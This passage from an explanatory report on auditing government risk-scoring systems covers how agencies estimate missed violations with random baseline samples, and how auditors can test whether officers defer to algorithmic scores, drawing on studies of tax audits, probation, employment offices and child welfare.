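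The strict officers made 1,000 more referrals, and their referrals produced 60 more violations, but the extra referrals had a hit rate of 6 percent only if the strict officers referred everything the lenient ones would have referred, plus 1,000 more. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which a similar assumption fails badly. Three judges decide the same mix of 600 negligent and 400 diligent people. The judge who finds the most people liable, 590, wrongly finds 20 of the diligent people liable. The judge who finds the fewest liable, 510, wrongly finds 180 of them liable. The first judge looks stricter overall but is far more lenient towards diligent people. Officers may likewise differ in skill or in what they look for, not just in how readily they refer.

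*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyses this approach more generally and describes the assumptions needed for exact answers as too strong. An auditor can still use the comparison to establish a minimum number of misses, but the comparison cannot reveal violations that even the strictest officers clear or that the system never flags.

| Method | Needs new examinations? | Misses it can reveal | What it depends on |
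|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline sample | Yes | Any that examiners can detect | A truly random draw and thorough examinations |
| Sampling below the threshold | Usually, at a border | Cases that scored just too low | Reviewers who can recognise a violation |
| Correction for partial verification | No | Mainly flags that officers cleared | Records of whatever influenced the officers |
| Strict and lenient officers | No | Flags that only lenient officers cleared | Similar cases for both groups |

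In the worked example, only the first method covers the 98,000 unflagged cases, which contained most of the missed violations. The other methods are worth using between baseline samples, or to decide which cases to sample more heavily.

### Whether the random stream is random

Before relying on a baseline sample, the auditor should find out how staff drew it. Canada inspects employers of temporary foreign workers partly under a legal trigger called "random". According to the published summary of *Algorithmic Impact Assessment - Temporary Foreign Worker Program Case Selection Algorithm* (2025), the system that selects some of these employers uses business rules and risk-based criteria. It may also draw employers at random within the groups those rules create. The results can show how common violations are among employers in general only if it does so and the agency knows each employer's chance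 of selection.

The US tax sample has also become less random. For tax year 2021, the IRS used machine learning to help select about 4,000 returns for its research programme. It drew 1,500 at random within subgroups, giving every return some chance of selection, and picked the other 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large tax change. Treating all 4,000 as a random sample would therefore exaggerate how much tax people underreport. In May 2025 the IRS said that work on a process for validating the selection models was on hold because of competing priorities.

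The low-risk containers that CBSA's marine officers referred in order to meet agreed volumes would not work as a baseline either. Officers chose them, perhaps for convenience, and nobody knows how likely any other container was to be chosen.

An auditor can check a supposedly random sample by comparing it with the population. If 30 percent of travellers arrive from one region, a random sample of 1,000 should include between about 270 and 330 of them, so a sample with 380 needs an explanation. The auditor should also compare the list of selected cases with the list of completed examinations. Suppose examiners skip 100 of 1,000 selected containers because they are hard to unload, and those 100 hold five of the ten violations in the sample. The agency will then underestimate its misses by almost half, even though the original draw was random.

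### Burden, cost and rarity

Random checks mostly fall on innocent people. In the worked example, 1,289 of the 1,300 baseline examinations find nothing, compared with 400 of the 500 referrals. Henderson and colleagues note that critics of random tax audits object to them for the same reason. Targeted checks also burden innocent people and tend to fall on the same groups repeatedly, whereas a random draw spreads the burden evenly. But spreading the burden evenly does not justify every kind of examination. Scanning a random container imposes little on its owner, but searching a random traveller's phone is a serious intrusion, so the agency may have to use a weaker check there and accept a less certain estimate. Where importers pay for examinations, as they do at Canadian ports, the agency could pay for the random ones.

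The baseline also takes staff time. If the agency had spent the same 1,300 examinations on flags that officers had cleared, it would have found about 26 violations instead of the 11 it found in its samples. Producing the estimate therefore meant finding about 15 fewer violations that year, although the agency could not have calculated this difference without a sample.

It has become harder for the IRS to maintain the sample of returns it examines for its research programme, which fell from about 45,000 for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate of the tax gap less certain and might make it hard to estimate particular types of income. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low earnings, fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. The IRS's examination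 and collection staff also shrank, from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

Auditors can avoid some of the loss by pooling several years of audits, as the IRS began doing in 2006. Combining three years into one estimate let it cut the yearly sample and keep the same statistical confidence. But a pooled estimate is slow to show a change, and the published estimates are already old. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projections for 2022 still draw on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the update due in autumn 2025 is late.

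The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". That is a reasonable question about any baseline, because some of the 490 violations that the hypothetical system missed may look exactly like innocent cases in the data, and no change to the score would catch them. Johnson, who set up the IRS's current research programme, agrees that the question is worth studying but argues that it should not delay the regular figures. An agency needs the total anyway, because it cannot work out what share of its misses is avoidable without it.

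Random sampling is impractical when violations are extremely rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one traveller in a million is a terrorist, an agency would have to examine about three million people at random and find none. No border agency could justify that. The auditor can instead check whether the system had flagged people whom police or foreign agencies caught after they crossed the border. If it had flagged eight of 40, that would suggest a recall of around 20 percent, although people who get caught may be more careless than those who don't. The agency can also run invented records through the system to see which it flags, but that tests only the methods the tester thought of. If neither kind of evidence exists, the auditor should report the system's recall as unknown, even if its hit rate is high.

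## How can an audit tell whether officers defer to the score?

An agency can estimate how many violations its officers catch without knowing how they decide. Some officers may weigh the score against the rest of the file, while others follow it without checking. When officers don't check the score, its errors pass into their referrals, even though the agency relies on them to catch those errors.

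### Four ways of responding to a score

An officer can follow a score or depart from it, and either choice can be sensible or careless. An auditor has to tell apart four patterns, shown here for a container that scores 75 when the threshold is 60.

| Pattern | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Justified reliance | Reads the file, finds nothing that outweighs a score with a good record, and refers the container |
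| Automation bias | Refers it although the file contains an innocent explanation, which the officer missed or ignored |
| Selective adherence | Refers it because the importer's nationality fits a stereotype, but clears similar containers with the same score |
| Unfounded override | Clears it on a hunch that has nothing to do with the risk |

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls the two forms of automation bias errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the system did not flag). Officers at a land crossing can correct an omission because they meet every traveller, unlike officers who receive only flagged cases. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

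The easiest figure for agencies to produce is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the officer's decision matches the score. It can't be used to tell these patterns apart. Suppose a system labels 1,000 files as high or low risk and gets 800 right. Three teams of officers each review all the files and agree with the system on 800 of them.

| | Agrees when the system is right | Agrees when the system is wrong | Correct decisions |
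|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Team B | 640 | 160 | 680 |
| Team C | 600 | 200 | 600 |

Team A corrects every error. Team B's overrides are no better than random, and team C overrides the system only when it is right. Officers who never overrode the system would make 800 correct decisions, which is more than team B or team C makes.

Researchers and journalists still use such rates. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) assesses whether human oversight is merely nominal by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A rejection rate near zero over thousands of cases is a reason to look closer, but team B would get a good grade for its high rate. AP reported that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with the risk scores about a third of the time. The workers therefore did not follow the scores blindly,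 but the rate does not show whether they disagreed about the right children.

### How Dutch probation staff used OXREC

The Dutch probation service had an agreement rate but little information to help interpret it. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, staff's final judgement of the risk of reoffending matched OXREC's result in 78 percent of cases in 2023 and 2024. For the tools staff use for sexual offences, the figure was 82.1 percent. The inspectors could not establish whether staff would have judged these people differently without OXREC.

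Some of the agreement must arise because staff and software use the same facts. In an earlier analysis cited by the inspectors, researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the OXREC score and the person's offending history most influenced the final judgement. The researchers did not consider the score decisive, although it was the strongest factor in judgements about violent reoffending.

Officially, the score only supplements professional judgement, and the training material tells staff that they may depart from it. But an internal training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also told them to use their judgement alongside the score, which makes little sense if their judgement is no better than chance. Staff who believed the podcast had little reason to trust their own doubts about a score.

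The inspectors also found that the training encouraged staff in some situations to adopt OXREC's result when it differed from their own. They cite a passage in the podcast about a person whom OXREC rates as low risk but staff consider medium risk. The speaker suggests checking whether the percentage is within a point or two of the medium category and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The passage is ambiguous, because a score just short of medium could equally support the staff member's view.

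The design of the software is stronger evidence. Staff first gather information about matters such as work, housing and attitude, then fill in OXREC, which is compulsory. The software shows them the result and immediately asks for their final judgement. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring, where a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. According to official descriptions, staff compare their own judgement with OXREC's result, but the service could not show what that judgement was before the score appeared. An extra question on the form could have recorded it.

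Staff who depart from the score must give reasons. The inspectors interviewed five employees and heard that OXREC counted as much as the employee's own assessment, reduced the need to think and to justify a conclusion, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some of the five said they still had to explain their assessment in full and could certainly depart from the score. Five employees are too few to represent three organisations, but their accounts are consistent with how the software works.

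Finally, the service did not teach staff enough about how OXREC works for them to recognise when it is less reliable. For example, someone who knew that OXREC does not account for serious mental illness would have good reason to override a low score for a client with psychosis.

### What officials do when they see a score

Researchers find out what a score changes by comparing decisions made with and without it. The canton of Fribourg in Switzerland did this at its public employment offices, where caseworkers recorded how long they expected each new job seeker to be out of work. The caseworkers then saw an algorithm's prediction for a random half of the job seekers. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses the results for 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

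The canton wanted caseworkers to concentrate on people likely to be unemployed for a long time. Instead, when caseworkers saw a prediction of a short spell, they became more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers left unemployment sooner. Caseworkers responded to the algorithm's predictions even though these explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own predictions.

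Arni and Körtner suspect that the caseworkers were avoiding blame. If the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment and the person was still out of work months later, a supervisor could more easily fault the caseworker. They developed this explanation to account for the results, so it still needs a separate test. But an auditor can use it to look beyond trust in the score and ask what happens to an officer who overrides it and turns out to be wrong.

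A randomised trial in child protection had a better outcome. In a US county, teams of about five workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that the teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of decisions. It also found, with a sample of 4,681, that children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer injury-related hospital admissions.

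The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. An auditor who measured only how closely workers followed the score would have seen little effect and missed the improvement. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to things it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. They used a simulation because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide.

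The researchers needed the hospital records because a hospital treats an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family. The records therefore gave them some information about outcomes in both cases. A border agency has few comparable sources and would usually need a baseline sample instead.

Similar tools have had smaller effects elsewhere. In another US county, a technical limitation meant that teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports, had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time. The comparison is weakened by the lack of data on which meetings took place in the morning before the tool was introduced.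 Still, an auditor who tests officers in the first month after a launch should test them again a year later.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which workers discussed 207 reports, some of them with a score. Workers changed a decision because of a high score only twice. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm relied too much on the family's past and lacked context.

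Those are fair criticisms of such a tool. But a worker who preferred their own opinion could give the same explanation, and a transcript can't show which was the real reason.

### When departing from the score helps

Discretion is useful if officials have relevant information that the system lacks. Two studies of taxation in Senegal offer mixed evidence on whether they do. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, attribute performance gaps in the property tax to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion, and consider algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base.

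For tax audits, however, inspectors made better selections than a transparent risk-scoring algorithm when each chose half of the annual audit programme. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the audits the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. An earlier version of the paper put the evasion gap at 89 percent, so its size is less certain than its direction. The researchers point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the poor data as reasons for the gap. Inspectors may also have worked harder on audits they had chosen themselves.

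Averages can hide large differences between officials. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, describes evidence from only 62 judges that the better ones may be more skilled at picking out relevant information the algorithm lacks. Given such differences, an agency could be wrong either to ban overrides or to encourage every officer to make more of them.

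Officials can also correct a score that is wrong. In Allegheny County, a technical fault fed incorrect inputs, often zeros, into the tool that scores calls to the child welfare hotline. The tool displayed scores from 1 to 20, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-risk calls without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

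Workers sent 66 percent of the calls with this "mandatory" label for investigation, and 57 percent when the label was a mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because when a score in this range was too low, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15 percent for the other calls in the range.

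Workers only partly corrected the errors, since they still sent most of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation. Except at the highest scores, they also corrected overestimates much less clearly than underestimates. A fuller analysis of the same tool found a slight tendency towards automation bias where workers needed a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the allegation, look up the original records and draw on experience from before the tool existed. Workers hired later may lack that experience. Correcting individual cases also did not lead the workers to discover the fault. As with the errors in OXREC, finding it required someone to compare the software's output with the correct output.

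### Following the score for some people and not for others

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system programmed to be fair and others from a discriminatory one. They were equally likely to follow either system, so an auditor could not have told from their agreement rate that one was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab's summary of the study (2025).

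That result concerns bias in the advice. With selective adherence, bias can enter through people's choices about whether to follow the advice, even when the advice itself is neutral. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) gives an example from Kentucky, where judges received risk assessments meant to reduce pretrial detention. The judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in release grew.

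Laboratory evidence is mixed. In experiments, people who assessed teachers with the help of a prediction showed no general automation bias. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Dutch civil servants in a further experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination.

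Uneven adherence can also protect people. In Virginia, a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it consistently, but they systematically departed from it. An auditor who finds that officers override the score more often for one group therefore has to look at the reasons for the overrides and their results before calling the difference discrimination.

### Six tests and what each can show

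No single test covers all four patterns, so an auditor should combine at least two.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before the score appears | How often the score changes an officer's mind | Whether officers rely on it more when it comes first |
| Blind second review | Whether officers decide differently without the score | Who is right |
| Outcomes of overrides | Whether officers' departures beat chance, or the score | Whether they checked the cases on which they agreed |
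| Referral rates around a threshold | Whether a label changes decisions | What happens far from the threshold |
| Time per case | Where a proper check was impossible | What officers did in longer reviews |
| Planted wrong scores | How far a wrong score moves officers | How they behave in live cases |

An audit can measure deference by having officers save a provisional decision before they see the score and make a final decision afterwards. As in Fribourg, the audit should withhold the score in a random half of cases, because people also change their minds on a second look. Suppose officers make provisional decisions on 1,000 files and then see the score for 500 of them. In each half, 150 provisional decisions conflict with the score. Officers change their decision to match the score in 60 of the 150 conflicts where they see it and in 15 of the 150 where they don't. Seeing the score therefore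 accounts for about 45 of the 60 changes, or 30 percent of the conflicts in that half.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists a simpler design, in which everyone performs each task first without the tool and then with it. An audit using that design would have attributed all 60 switches to the score. Even the better design may understate everyday deference, since people tend to defend opinions they have written down. For the same reason, an agency might want to keep the extra step permanently.

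In a blind second review, a second officer receives the same file without the score or the first decision. Because two officers often disagree even without a score, the auditor needs a comparison group of second reviewers who do see it. If second officers confirm 80 percent of referrals with the score and 60 percent without it, seeing the score raises agreement by about 20 percentage points. The auditor also has to mix in files that the system never flagged, or the reviewers will guess that every file had a high score.

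**Outcomes of overrides.** This test checks whether officers clear the right flags. Suppose the system flags 1,000 containers, 100 of which hold contraband, and officers clear 400. If they had chosen those 400 at random, about 40 would hold contraband. If they had cleared the 400 with the lowest scores, the number might be 25. A baseline sample of the cleared containers suggests the real number is 15, so the officers are adding information beyond the score. A result of 40 would mean their overrides are no better than chance, and 60 would mean they tend to clear the wrong containers. The auditor should separate the results by officer where each has enough cases, because the combined results may obscure a skilled minority among colleagues who guess.

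**Referral rates around a threshold.** Cases that score 59 and 60 are almost equally risky, but the system may label only the second "high risk". If officers review both, a sudden jump in referrals at 60 shows the effect of the label. For example, if they refer 12 percent of 300 cases just below the threshold and 30 percent of 300 just above it, the jump is 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 24.

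*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a similar effect among bail judges, who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with the recommendations making mistakes less damaging for the judges, because they could share the blame.

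A jump at the threshold does not prove automation bias if agency policy is to treat the two groups differently. The auditor should also count the cases on each side of the threshold. An unusual cluster at 59 may mean staff are changing an answer to keep cases below it. If officers see only flagged cases, the auditor has no officer decisions below the threshold to compare.

**Time per case.** Logs show how long an officer had a file open and which documents they looked at. An officer who accepts a high score after 20 seconds without opening the cargo declaration has not checked it. A longer time is weaker evidence of a check, since the officer may have been on the telephone while the file was open. Comparing the average time for agreements and overrides can also mislead. If the agency requires a written reason only for overrides, they will take longer even when officers read the other cases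 just as carefully.

### Planting wrong scores

The most direct test is to show officers scores that the auditor knows are wrong. In live cases, this could lead officers to search an innocent person or let a smuggler through, so the test should use old files in a training environment.

Suppose an auditor selects 400 old files that each contain a few suspicious details but whose correct score is low. The auditor randomly assigns 200 to appear with a wrongly high score and 200 to appear without one. Officers refer 120 of the first group, or 60 percent, and 70 of the second, or 35 percent. The wrong score therefore raised the referral rate by 25 percentage points.

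The standard error of this difference is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200), or about 4.8 points, which gives a 95 percent range of about 15 to 35 points. Without a score, officers would have cleared about 130 of the 200 files in the first group. With the wrong score they cleared 80, so the score changed the decision in at least about 50 of those 130 files, or 38 percent.

This shows that the score influences officers, but that influence can be justified. An officer who cannot see the inputs may reasonably trust a score that is usually right. To test for automation bias, the auditor has to give each file evidence that contradicts the score and that a careful officer would find, such as an examination report clearing the same goods the week before. The auditor can then check the logs to see whether officers who followed the score had opened the report.

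How much the 25 points matter depends on how often a high score is correct in ordinary use. Suppose a high score raises the referral rate by 25 percentage points, both for containers with contraband and for those without. If half of all high-scoring containers hold contraband, this increase adds 12 or 13 good referrals for every 100 high scores, and as many fruitless ones. If only five in 100 do, it adds about one good referral and 24 fruitless ones.

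The same exercise can reveal selective adherence if the auditor randomly varies the nationality in otherwise identical files, but this takes many more files. With 100 files in each of four groups, a wrong score might raise referrals from 35 to 65 percent for one nationality and from 35 to 47 percent for another. The two effects differ by 18 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

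These ranges assume that each decision is independent, which is not quite true when one officer handles many files. Giving every officer a mixture of files with and without scores prevents a few unusually strict officers from distorting the comparison. But an officer who spots one wrong score may distrust the next, so one file would affect the decision on another. Using separate groups of officers avoids this but requires more officers. In either design, officers may be more or less careful when they know that nobody will be searched. A good result in training therefore needs support from evidence from live decisions, such as the outcomes of overrides.

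### Does human oversight justify using the score?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight let leaders shift blame onto officers and let agencies justify adopting flawed or controversial systems on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. Green also argues that this oversight does not fix the systems, because people are poor at it. In the experiments Green reviews, people discounted accurate recommendations, relied on inaccurate ones and usually misjudged when to depart from them. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

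The usual reply is that poor results come from poorly designed review, and that officers with enough training, time and authority can do better. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes a version of this position. It accepts that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability, but maintains that oversight can be meaningful if an agency structures it carefully around the limits of both the system and its users.

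The field studies partly support the reply. Workers in Allegheny County could consult the original records, and the teams studied by Grimon and Mills understood what went into the score, had information that it didn't include and discussed each case together. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance, while making people socially accountable for their decisions reduces it. These findings don't show that an agency can fix its oversight with a training course. Training can also encourage deference, as OXREC's podcast did when it presented the score as something to trust.

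Legal compliance may not tell an auditor much either. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight explicitly mention automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. Under these rules, the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to remain aware of the tendency. An agency could cite a training slide as evidence of awareness while its officers went on accepting wrong scores.

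Green's demand for evidence before deployment is therefore the better rule for an auditor, even though the more positive studies show that review can work. The auditor should ask the agency which errors it expects officers to catch, and then check whether officers are able to catch them. An officer cannot question an input they cannot see, and has little reason to override a score if only overrides require a supervisor's signature. If the agency justifies a high error rate by saying that officers will correct the errors, a test with planted errors should show that they do. Without that evidence, the auditor should assess the system as if officers corrected none of its errors.
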